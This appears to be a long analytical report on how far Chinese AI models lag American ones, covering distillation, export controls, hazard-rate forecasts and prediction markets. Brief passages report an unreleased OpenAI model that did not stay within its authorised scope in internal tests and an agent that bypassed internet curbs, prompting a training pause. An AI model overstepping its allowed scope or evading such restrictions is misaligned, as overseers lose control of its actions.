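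By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would total two to five trillion tokens.

Volume is a poor guide to benefit, though. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, fewer than 920 distilled examples were enough to improve a model's reasoning notably. The experiments in *The Distillation Game* (2026) show how much the gain can vary from one test to another. They used a small model with three billion parameters and compared training on questions and answers alone with training on the worked solutions of leading American models:

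| Test | Before training | Questions and answers only | Worked solutions from American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52% to 55% |
| MATH (harder problems) | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12% to 16% |

Distillation greatly improved the model's results on the easy test but added at most five points on the hard one. A much larger model might learn more from the same solutions, so the table doesn't show what Moonshot gained from Claude.

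Reinforcement learning limits what a lab can copy. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power, so a lab can't substitute another model's answers. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation, or training on another model's answers, mostly gives a model a starting point and that the real jumps in capability come from reinforcement learning. The researcher suspects that Chinese labs choose distillation because it is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. China has plenty of experts who could write them, so losing access to Claude would raise costs without stopping progress.

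The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness in cyber tasks comes from distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of this skill. But CAISI put GLM-5.2, from another company accused of distillation, four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. If blocked answers were the main reason for K3's weakness, GLM-5.2 should have shown the same pattern. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) also cites the cyber skills of the earlier GLM-5.1 as evidence that distilled models aren't always inferior.

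Z.ai and Moonshot reportedly slowed down after American labs improved their defences against distillation, which is more direct evidence that distillation had been helping the Chinese labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, cites a person who said that better safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. The sources are anonymous, and none said how many weeks of delay the safeguards had caused.

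Companies probably differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs are short of good data, while labs inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. It noted in support that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling its models, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of doing so.

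The evidence still best fits Toner's judgement in April that distillation gave Chinese labs at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so quickly. The agencies called distillation "core", but nothing they published supports so strong a claim.

### Why the lag has stayed near seven months

The further behind a follower is, the more it can learn from others. This can keep its lag roughly steady even if it would progress more slowly than the leader on its own.

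For example, suppose the leader gains 14 ECI points a year. The follower would gain 10 on its own, plus half a point a year for every point of the gap by learning from the leader. When the gap is 8 points, the follower gains 10 + 4 = 14 points a year, the same as the leader. A smaller gap would grow and a larger one would shrink, so the gap settles at 8 points, or just under seven months of progress. These rates are invented to reproduce the observed lag, but they show why a country with fewer resources need not fall steadily further behind.

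Suppose that new safeguards halve what the follower learns, to a quarter of a point for every point of the gap. The follower's pace first drops to 12 points a year, as in the earlier example, and the lag grows from 6.9 months to 8.4 in the first year. The lag would eventually settle at 13.7 months, when the gap reaches 16 points and the follower is again gaining 14 a year. Making copying harder can therefore double a lead in the long run but lengthen it only modestly in the first year.

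### Computing power and export controls

Anthropic, which supports tighter controls, says computing power is the most important ingredient in frontier models and that democracies have a substantial lead in it. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip is designed for up to two quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's Rubin at 35 to 50 quadrillion. Rubin's advantage in memory bandwidth, which also limits speed, is only about fivefold.

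A difference in computing power can be converted into a lag in time. Suppose that each year the leader's training compute grows fourfold and better methods make each unit of compute three times as productive. The leader's "effective" compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months.

If a new rule halved the follower's compute but let it keep growing, the lag would increase once, by about 3.3 months. If the rule instead stopped that growth, the follower's effective compute would triple each year only through better methods, and the lag would grow by almost seven months every year. A ban that Chinese labs can get around once, by finding another supplier or another country, would therefore cause a one-time increase in the lag, while a lasting limit on compute growth would keep widening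 it.

Since 2022 the United States has required licences for exporting Nvidia's H100 and similar chips to China. Chinese labs could still rent such chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres outside the United States to have a licence if they provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department will decide case by case, so some rentals may continue.

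Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Tom's Hardware blamed the delay on reduced access to chips. The Business Times instead attributed it partly to anti-distillation safeguards, and reported that the chip rule might push the release back further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The second account fits the dates better, because the rule took effect on 19 November and can hardly explain much of a delay that same month.

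Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. By the sawtooth rule, doubling the interval to 12 months would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. China's overall lag would grow less if another Chinese lab released a strong model in the meantime.

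Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, though Chinese chips have disappointed before. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

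Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term but China to become less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time. He thinks limits on distillation will hurt sooner because they affect post-training, while limits on computing power will mainly affect the large initial training runs (pretraining) that give new flagship models their basic abilities. The division is probably less clear, because reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, also needs a great deal of computing power.

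### Talent, electricity and data

Qian argues that neither China's engineers, nor its power stations, nor its data is likely to change who leads during a slowdown in American development. People who expect China to catch up often point to these factors.

On talent, Qian cites research that followed 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. This is good evidence against a mass return to China, but weak evidence about people who never left. Chinese labs also pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments. Qian notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That may be a disadvantage, but it also shows that a company so small could still build models only months behind the frontier.

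China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian discounts this because China generates less per person and its industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. The per-person figure seems irrelevant, since a data centre needs a large supply in one place. Her better argument is that electricity is useless without chips to run on it. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, so it could become an advantage if China learned to make enough of them.

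The claim about data rests on China's surveillance and its control of its own internet. But only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and the country's biggest platforms don't let outsiders collect their content. Chinese and American labs therefore pretrain on much the same text. Qian also cites an estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power would rise from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Post-training needs specialised examples and practice tasks, and China's industry for producing them is still young. The evidence supports Qian here, though *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* adds that China could build up that industry fairly quickly.

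### Models that labs hold back

A lab can be further ahead than its public models suggest. For example, most customers had to wait two months after the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview for Fable 5. In September OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released its next public flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, only after Anthropic had taken first place on ECI in November. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in October might have lengthened OpenAI's public lead, but outsiders don't know how it would have scored.

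Holding back a finished model changes the public lead without changing what the lab can build. It may protect the internal lead, because rivals can't distil a model without access to it. But it delays the revenue and practical experience that customers bring.

A training pause, by contrast, slows the leader itself. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even if all its progress had stopped, at 14 points a year OpenAI would have lost only about half a point. OpenAI paused training again in late September, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Pauses of a few weeks could easily decide which American lab is first, since many lead changes involve smaller margins,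 but they would barely affect a seven-month lead over China.

### How far could American labs slow down?

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks the lead over China limits how far American labs can do this alone. If they slow down by more than the lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pass them.

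If Chinese labs continue at 14 points a year and the lead is seven months, American labs could stop completely for seven months, work at half speed for 14 or work at three-quarters speed for 28 before Chinese labs caught up. In each case they would give up seven months of progress. Catching up would probably take longer than this, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from American models as the gap closed. With the invented rates used earlier, American labs working at half speed would stay ahead for about 20 months instead of 14.

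Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A seven-month lead doesn't provide that much time, which is why he also wants tighter controls to make the lead as large as possible, and why the last step of his plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Qian replies that no lead would ever count as large enough. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be sufficient, and none had a clear answer. If the demand comes from anxiety, as she thinks, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

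Her argument is consistent with Amodei's arithmetic, since a lead of a given size does allow a slowdown of a given size. But it shows that his proposal is incomplete as a policy. Unless governments agree in advance on how large a lead would be enough and how to measure it, someone can always argue for waiting. An agreed threshold would also have to allow for the sawtooth pattern in the measured lag.

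So far neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to slow down. President Trump has said that the United States can't afford to lose its lead (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, the lab with the best system might improve faster and gain a lead that rivals never close. Whether this happens depends partly on how one measures the lead.

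If every lab speeds up in the same way when its models reach a given level, the follower goes through the same acceleration as the leader, seven months later. Its lag stays at seven months, but the gap in capability widens because each month brings more progress. The lag itself grows only if the leader has something that the follower won't get later, such as enough computing power to run thousands of AI researchers.

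A follower may also use the leader's products to get some of the benefit of a capability before developing it. The American agencies alleged that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and refine software internally. A leader could prevent this by not releasing its best model.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic reported the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models for these ratings, and Claude can lead a task without speeding up the whole research process.

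Public scores show much less of a change. Epoch's trend line predicted a top score of about 165 on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Astra scored 166. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could do all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. No American lab had moved clearly ahead by November, when first place changed hands again.

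These results don't rule out the acceleration that Amodei describes. Labs may have begun training Astra before the acceleration started, and the strongest systems may still be internal. If the American frontier did speed up in the summer, the lag of Chinese models would not start to reflect that until early 2027, for the reason given with the formula.

### What economists expect of leaders and challengers

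Economists have studied the same question in other industries, and their models disagree about whether leaders tend to stay ahead. Gilbert and Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) explains why they might. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year, and a challenger could enter its market with a new invention, after which each would earn 4. The monopolist would pay up to 6 a year to get the invention first, while the challenger would pay only up to 4. The monopolist outbids the challenger because competition would reduce their total profit from 10 to 8.

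Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) reaches the opposite conclusion, that first place tends to change hands, by assuming that nobody knows when an invention will arrive. If the incumbent earns 4 a year from an old product, and a new one would earn 10 but make the old one worthless, the incumbent would gain only 6 a year by inventing it. A challenger would gain the full 10, so it invests more.

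*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) sets out the third model, in which a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. When competition is strong, firms that are level usually invest the most, because even a small advance lets one of them escape a price war.

This step-by-step model fits the American labs best. They are close together, the median new record has been only two points higher than the last, and each lab keeps releasing models to get ahead of the others. OpenAI's repeated beating of its own records resembles the behavior of Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent, but their argument depends on an invention that one firm can keep from the rest, and no lab has managed that for long. Reinganum's argument is also weaker here, because a lab that held back a new model to protect sales of its old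 one would soon lose those sales to a rival.

Between countries, the step-by-step model explains why Chinese labs have followed American labs closely without overtaking them. Most of what they learn from American models helps them catch up, but to get ahead they would need better methods of their own or more computing power. The United States hasn't relaxed, even though its nearest foreign rival is months behind, because each American lab's closest competitor is another American lab. The lead over China is largely a by-product of that competition.

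Export controls resemble the behavior of Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent more closely than anything the labs do. The US government accepts lost chip sales to keep a challenger out, much as the monopolist pays more for an invention than it would be worth to anyone else. Losing American chips increases China's reward for making its own, and Reinganum's model suggests that a challenger with little to lose will invest heavily in the attempt.

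## How can past leads be turned into a forecast?

The lengths of past leads are a reasonable basis for forecasting how long a model or a lab will stay in first place, because the top model and the top lab have both changed often. No other country has yet taken first place from the United States, so a forecast of that change needs a different basis, such as the length of the American lead so far, the size of the gap, or the history of other technologies. These methods give probabilities from 2% to 33% that a Chinese model will take first place on ECI within a year.

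### Hazard rates for models and labs

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a lead still standing will end. If it is constant, a two-month-old lead is no more likely to end next week than a new one. The chance that a lead lasts at least a time t is then

S(t) = e^(−ht)

where h is the hazard rate. The only input is the typical length of past leads. The Decoder gave a median of about seven weeks for models since early 2024, so half of all leads should survive seven weeks. That makes h equal to ln 2 / 7, or about 0.099 a week. Over 13 weeks, the formula gives e^(−0.099 × 13), or 0.28. A new record holder would have a 28% chance of still being first three months later.

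The actual record is worse than that. Sixteen models took and then lost first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and only two of them, o1-mini and o1, lasted longer than 13 weeks. The formula is too generous because the hazard rises with the age of the lead:

| Age of the lead | Leads that reached this age | Leads that ended at this age | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 21 days | 16 | 0 | 0% |
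| 22 to 42 days | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| 43 to 63 days | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 64 to 84 days | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 85 to 105 days | 2 | 2 | 100% |

With a constant hazard, 26% of the surviving leads would end in every three-week period, including the first. In fact none of the 16 ended that early, probably because a lab that has just lost first place seldom has a better model ready. (It can happen: Claude Fable 5.1 led for only two days in September 2026.)

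The age of a lead therefore matters to the forecast. If the hazard is constant, a model that has already led for six weeks has a 55% chance of leading for another six. Only two of the nine models that led for six weeks did so. Sixteen leads are too few to estimate the hazard at each age precisely, but a forecaster should give a lead that is already two months old a lower chance of lasting than a constant hazard implies.

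The nine lab tenures in first place completed by June 2026 lasted 131 days on average. If the hazard is constant, a lab's chance of losing first place is about 1/131 each day, and its chance of holding first place without a break for 180 days is e^(−180/131), or 25%. A constant hazard fits labs better than it fits models. For labs, it implies a median tenure of 91 days, close to the actual median of 84.

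Nine tenures are too few for a precise estimate. The 90% interval for the true mean is 82 to 252 days, which puts the chance of an unbroken 180 days anywhere between 11% and 49%. The pooled estimate of 25% is also too low for OpenAI, whose tenures averaged 203 days, which implies a 41% chance. It is much too high for Anthropic and Google, whose tenures averaged 42 days, which implies about 1%.

Leaving out leads that are still running would bias the estimate towards short leads, because long leads are the most likely to be unfinished. The usual remedy is to divide the total days in first place, including those of the unfinished lead, by the number of leads that have ended. By 3 December 2026, labs had held first place for 1,360 days in total, and 11 leads had ended, or 12 if GPT-6.2 Astra overtook Fable 5.2. The mean lead is therefore 124 or 113 days, and the chance of holding first place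 for an unbroken 180 days is 23% or 20%.

### Why 25% and 69% are both right

The lab in first place on one date was also in first place 180 days later in 69% of cases, far more often than the hazard calculation might suggest. The difference is that a lab can lose first place and regain it. The 1,003 starting dates behind the 69% divide as follows:

| What happened over the next 180 days | Starting dates | Share |
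|---|---|---|
| The lab kept first place throughout | 222 | 22% |
| The lab lost first place but held it again on day 180 | 475 | 47% |
| Another lab was first on day 180 | 306 | 31% |

The 22% in the top row is close to the 25% from the hazard rate. Most of the 69% comes from OpenAI losing the lead and taking it back.

A slightly larger model can include these recoveries. Let a be the rate at which OpenAI loses first place and b the rate at which it regains it. If OpenAI leads today, the chance that it leads after t days is

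P(t) = s + (1 − s)e^(−(a + b)t), where s = b/(a + b)

OpenAI's tenures averaged 203 days and its rivals' 42, so a is 1/203 and b is 1/42. This makes the long-run share s 83%. After 180 days the second term is almost zero, so P is also 83%. In the record, OpenAI was in first place on 82% of the dates when it had been leading 180 days before. The two numbers should be close because they come from the same tenures, but their agreement shows that two rates are enough to explain the 69%.

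All these calculations depend on the future resembling the past. OpenAI's last two completed tenures were shorter than its average, so a forecaster might reasonably give older ones less weight.

### A change that has never happened

American models had held first place on ECI for 3.7 years by 3 December 2026. No change of country is on record, so there is no average tenure from which to calculate a hazard rate. Dividing zero changes by 3.7 years would give a rate of zero, which can't be right.

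The mathematician Laplace proposed that after n trials in which an event never happened, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If each calendar year from 2023 to 2026 is a trial, the chance of a change next year is 1/6, or 17%. But if each month is a trial, the same rule gives 21% over the next 12 months. The length of a trial is an arbitrary choice, so it should not affect the answer.

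Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, solved this problem by treating time as continuous. Changes arrive at random at an unknown rate λ per year. If λ were known, the chance of no change in t years would be e^(−λt). Since it is unknown, the forecaster averages over all possible rates and gives more weight to those that make T quiet years likely. With weights proportional to λ^(k−1)e^(−λT), the average is

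P(no change in t years) = (T/(T + t))^k

The number k works like a count of changes already seen. The true count is zero, but setting k to zero makes the formula give a probability of one that no change will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding one imaginary change, which makes k equal to 1. They reach the same result by dividing Laplace's trials into ever shorter periods. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative in statistics, sets k to ½, which turns the formula into a square root.

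| Prior | Chance of no change in a year | Chance of a change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 3.7/4.7 = 79% | 21% |
| k = ½ | √(3.7/4.7) = 89% | 11% |

The evidence is the same in both rows. The chance almost doubles purely because of what the forecaster believed before looking at it.

Other priors give even lower figures. Laplace's rule gives no weight to the possibility that an event never happens, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wanted a rule that does. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* sets out a form in which the chance of an exception after n trials without one is 1/(n + 2)². After four years without the event, this gives a 3% chance in the fifth. A forecaster who thinks the American lead might outlast the period that matters would want a figure closer to Haldane's than to 21%, though it would be a mistake to assume the lead is permanent.

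The forecast also depends on the starting date. Epoch's standard scores begin in 2023, but OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. If American models have led since then, the quiet period is 6.5 years, and the two figures in the table fall to 13% and 7%.

Forecasts from the version with k = 1 have so far been pessimistic about the American lead. In March 2024, after one year of data, it would have given a 50% chance of a change within the next year, and in March 2025 a 33% chance. No change came in either year. This is only weak evidence against the rule, which implied a one-in-three chance of two years without a change. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives poor guidance when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and they recommend using other information where it exists.

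The rule ignores the size of the gap, so it gives the same 21% whether the best Chinese model is half a point behind or 20 points behind. One release would probably not close a typical gap of 8 points. In Epoch AI's September data, the largest single rise in the best Chinese score since the start of 2024 was about 7.5 points, when DeepSeek-V2 came out. A Chinese lab would more likely need two large improvements, and Moonshot AI, for example, usually takes six months between major releases.

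A rough adjustment is to assume that no change can happen in the first six months and apply the formula only to the remaining six. With k = 1, the chance of a change falls from 21% to 12%, and with k = ½ it falls from 11% to 6%.

No Chinese model overtook the American frontier in the 3.7 years to 1 September 2026, but this record would be much less useful for forecasting if a Chinese lab came close. The best Chinese model was within three points of the frontier on only about 77 days, 64 after DeepSeek R1 and 13 after Qwen3-235B Thinking. For most of the period the best Chinese model was further behind, so it is unsurprising that none overtook.

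### Projecting both frontiers

A crossing model starts from the gap between the leader and the follower, projects both scores with uncertainty, and calculates the chance that the follower is ahead on one of its release dates. The example here is a Chinese follower seven months behind in early December 2026. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, seven months is about 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

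The calculation needs four inputs.

- **The trends.** In the basic case both frontiers rise by 14 points a year, so the expected gap stays at 8 points.
- **The scatter of single releases.** Between September 2024 and July 2026, 14 Chinese models set a national record. On release day they were between about 3 and 10 points below the American frontier. The average was 6.3 points and the standard deviation 2.2.
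- **The uncertainty in relative pace.** One country may speed up or slow down compared with the other. A standard deviation of 3 points a year is about right for the past two years, in which the gap typically changed by 3.5 points from one date to the same date a year later.
- **The release dates.** The example uses March for Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 and June for Moonshot's Kimi K4, and assumes two more strong Chinese releases in September and December.

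The total spread at a release t years ahead combines the scatter and the uncertainty in pace:

spread = √(2.2² + (3t)²)

The chance that the follower is ahead is the chance that a normally distributed error exceeds the gap. Dividing the gap by the error's standard deviation gives the number of standard deviations the error must exceed for the follower to be ahead.

| Release | Expected gap | Spread | Standard deviations needed | Chance of being ahead |
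|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.03% |
| June 2027 | 8 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| September 2027 | 8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| December 2027 | 8 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.6% |

The chance that at least one of the four releases takes first place is at least 1.6%, the highest chance for any single release. It would be 2.3% if the four results were independent, but they aren't, because a country that has sped up by September will probably still be ahead of schedule in December. A reasonable estimate is therefore between the two, at about 2%.

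Almost all of this comes from the last two releases. If the December model slipped into 2028, the chance would drop to well under 1%. A forecaster should therefore check which major releases are likely to fall just before or after the question's deadline.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Expected gap after a year | Chance of a Chinese model taking first place within the year |
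|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 2% |
| Chinese models gain 12 points a year | 10 points | 0.5% |
| The gap starts at 6.3 points | 6.3 points | 5 to 8% |
| The uncertainty in pace is 6 points a year | 8 points | 11 to 17% |
| Chinese models gain 18 points a year | 4 points | 14 to 20% |
| American models gain only 7 points a year | 1 point | 39 to 53% |

The bottom row shows the effect of a long American slowdown. If American labs worked at half speed while Chinese labs did not slow down, the chance of the leading country changing within a year would rise to roughly 50%.

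The row on pace is more worrying for the method because doubling one uncertain input, from 3 to 6, raises the chance from 2% to more than 11%, although the expected gap stays the same. Two years of data are far too little to show which value is better. They also include no major change in the two countries' relative pace, so the 2% estimate assumes that the next year will resemble the last two.

Trends sometimes break. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models had reached only 135.6 by late February 2025, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had already scored 142.7. A forecaster who had extended that line would have been about seven points too low, an error almost as large as the current gap between the countries. If a Chinese lab were the first to find the next method like reasoning, a forecaster relying on past scatter around the trend would have almost no warning.

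Epoch's projection of the American frontier allows for more of this uncertainty than a single trend line does. Epoch refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of its scores and adds the scatter of individual models around each line. For a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, the central estimate is 170 and the 90% interval runs from 166.2 to 176.4. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in the September data, scored 157.3. A Chinese successor would have to score about nine points higher than K3 to reach the bottom of that interval.

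The same method shows why first place moves so easily between American labs. A lab only two points behind, with the same spreads and four releases in the year, has a 30% to 68% chance of taking first place at least once.

### Bombs, satellites and supercomputers

Leads in other technologies can show whether the American lead in AI is unusually long or short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected several examples in a table of technology races in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), among them the fission bomb and the first satellites. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarises his finding as a gap of a few months to a few years between the leading project and the next. The dates of four well-known races fit that range:

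| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 or February 1962 | 3 weeks or 10 months |

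By this standard, China's average lag of seven months in AI is not unusual. Two of the lags depend on how the achievement is defined. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion and did not use the American device's two-stage design. Soviet scientists first tested a two-stage device in 1955. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, made a suborbital flight, and John Glenn reached orbit nine months later.

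These races may mislead us about AI because each had a fixed goal. Once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, it had caught up on that milestone for good, but the AI frontier keeps moving, so a follower has to keep catching up. The table also leaves out programmes that never caught up. We can use it to estimate how late a strong rival tends to arrive, but not how often the follower then takes the lead.

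Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it would control the future. He argued that a lead of a few months would be decisive if AI progress became fast enough for the leading project to finish before the next one started. In the same guide, the researcher Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, so larger groups overtake it. His argument fits the short leads of single labs rather well. It applies less well to the United States, which has several of the strongest labs and so is hardly a small group.

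The TOP500 list of supercomputers is a better match in one respect, because its frontier also keeps moving. The list has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year since June 1993, and the country in first place changed 13 times up to June 2022:

| Country | Completed tenures in years, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5, 0.5, 5, 6, 1, 2 | 15 |
| Japan | 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1, 2 | 8.5 |
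| China | 0.5, 5 | 5.5 |

Countries held first place for a median of two years and a mean of 2.2. The United States regained it in June 2022 and still held it in November 2025. First place changed hands 13 times in 32.5 years, or 0.4 times a year, which gives a 33% chance of a change within any one year. At that rate, a country would keep first place for 3.7 years or more about 23% of the time, so the American run in AI would be fairly long but not remarkable.

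The 33% is probably much too high for AI. A government can take first place on the TOP500 by paying for one very large machine. Japan did this in 2002 with the Earth Simulator, which was about five times as fast as the American machine it replaced. No Chinese AI model has made a comparable jump. Buying a computer is also simpler than training a frontier model, and no American export controls held Japan back in the 1990s and 2000s.

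The list also omits machines that their owners choose not to enter, and AI rankings have a similar problem. China had reportedly built machines by 2021 that would have competed for first place, but did not enter them. The official record shows Japan in the lead at that time, but it may not have been.

For the next six months or so, the crossing model deserves the most weight because it is the only method here that uses the size of the gap. Over several years, the starting gap matters less, a change in relative pace becomes more likely, and the cruder historical rates become more useful. A 3% to 10% chance that a Chinese model takes first place on ECI in the year to December 2027 seems reasonable. This range is above the basic 2%, to allow for a break in the trend, and mostly below the 6% to 12% from the adjusted zero-event rule.

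### Wording the question

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. "Will China overtake the United States in AI by the end of 2027?" fails that test, since Chinese models have already come first on individual benchmarks. A better version is:

*On 31 December 2027, will a model from a developer headquartered in China have a higher ECI score than every model from developers headquartered elsewhere? The lead must be more than one point. Only models that the general public could use by that date count. The scores are those on Epoch AI's website on 31 January 2028.*

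Each part of this wording settles something that could otherwise change the answer.

Naming a single index as the forecast's measure prevents arguments over which ranking counts. For example, GPT-6 Astra led ECI in early September 2026 but tied for first on the Artificial Analysis index.

The forecast probability depends on how the question words its date. A Chinese model that leads for a few weeks in the summer and then loses first place counts if the wording is "at any time before 31 December", but not if it is "on 31 December". The two versions have similar probabilities when one side is unlikely to overtake the other. The difference is much larger for labs, which often lose the lead and regain it.

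**Unreleased models.** Without a rule on access, someone could claim that an unreleased model, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, was the real leader. Unreleased models would also be hard to score, because they may lack the four benchmark results that Epoch AI requires. The same requirement can delay the score of a model released in the last days of December, so the question allows an extra month for scores.

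Epoch AI recalculates old ECI scores when it adds benchmarks. In July 2026, it announced that it was tracking another 13 benchmarks and that seven of its latest additions fed into ECI. Such changes can reverse the answer to a question that seemed settled. Epoch AI's scores at the time showed Google with the top model on 31 December 2025, but its September 2026 scores showed OpenAI with the top model on that date. Fixing the date on which the scores are read avoids this problem.

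The forecast for labs changes substantially if near-equal scores count as ties. Under the ordinary rule, any higher score takes first place, and the lead passed from one lab to another nine times in the 1,183 days up to June 2026. If a challenger must win by more than one point, the margin Epoch uses to compare American and Chinese models, there are only six changes. Claude 3 Opus never takes the lead from GPT-4, so OpenAI has no lead to regain with GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Fable 5 doesn't overtake GPT-5.5 Pro. The mean time between changes rises from 131 days to 197, and the chance that a lab keeps first place for 180 days without a break rises from 25% to 40%.

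## What do prediction markets and expert panels forecast, and how accurate have they been?

Prediction markets have not clearly done better than assuming that the leading company will stay in first place. In June 2026, traders correctly expected Anthropic to keep the lead for another three weeks. Around the start of that year, they had expected Google to lead in March and June, but Anthropic led both times. Individual experts have underestimated how quickly American rivals would catch up and probably slightly overestimated how quickly open-weight models would. This evidence does not show how accurate expert panels are.

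### How the markets work

Polymarket and Kalshi are exchanges where people bet on future events by trading contracts. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders read its price as a probability (Fortune, 2026). On 12 January 2026, a contract on Google in Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) cost 79 cents. A trader who put Google's chance at 85% would expect to gain six cents by buying it, while one who put it at 70% would expect to gain nine cents by selling. Such trades push the price towards the traders' combined estimate.

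The price is still only a rough probability. The last trade may be old, and buyers and sellers may be far apart on price. A contract can also settle in a way nobody expected. Cardi B danced in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, and Kalshi couldn't decide whether she had "performed". So it paid out at the last price before trading stopped, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no.

The monthly AI contracts leave less room for argument because they settle on Arena, the website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Both exchanges use its text leaderboard without "style control", a correction for the length and formatting of answers. Their other rules differ, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026):

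| December 2026 rules | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Traders bet on | a company | a named model |
| Time of the check on 31 December | noon, New York time | 10 a.m., New York time |
| If models tie on rank | higher Arena score, then alphabetical order of companies | higher Arena score, then more votes, then earlier release |

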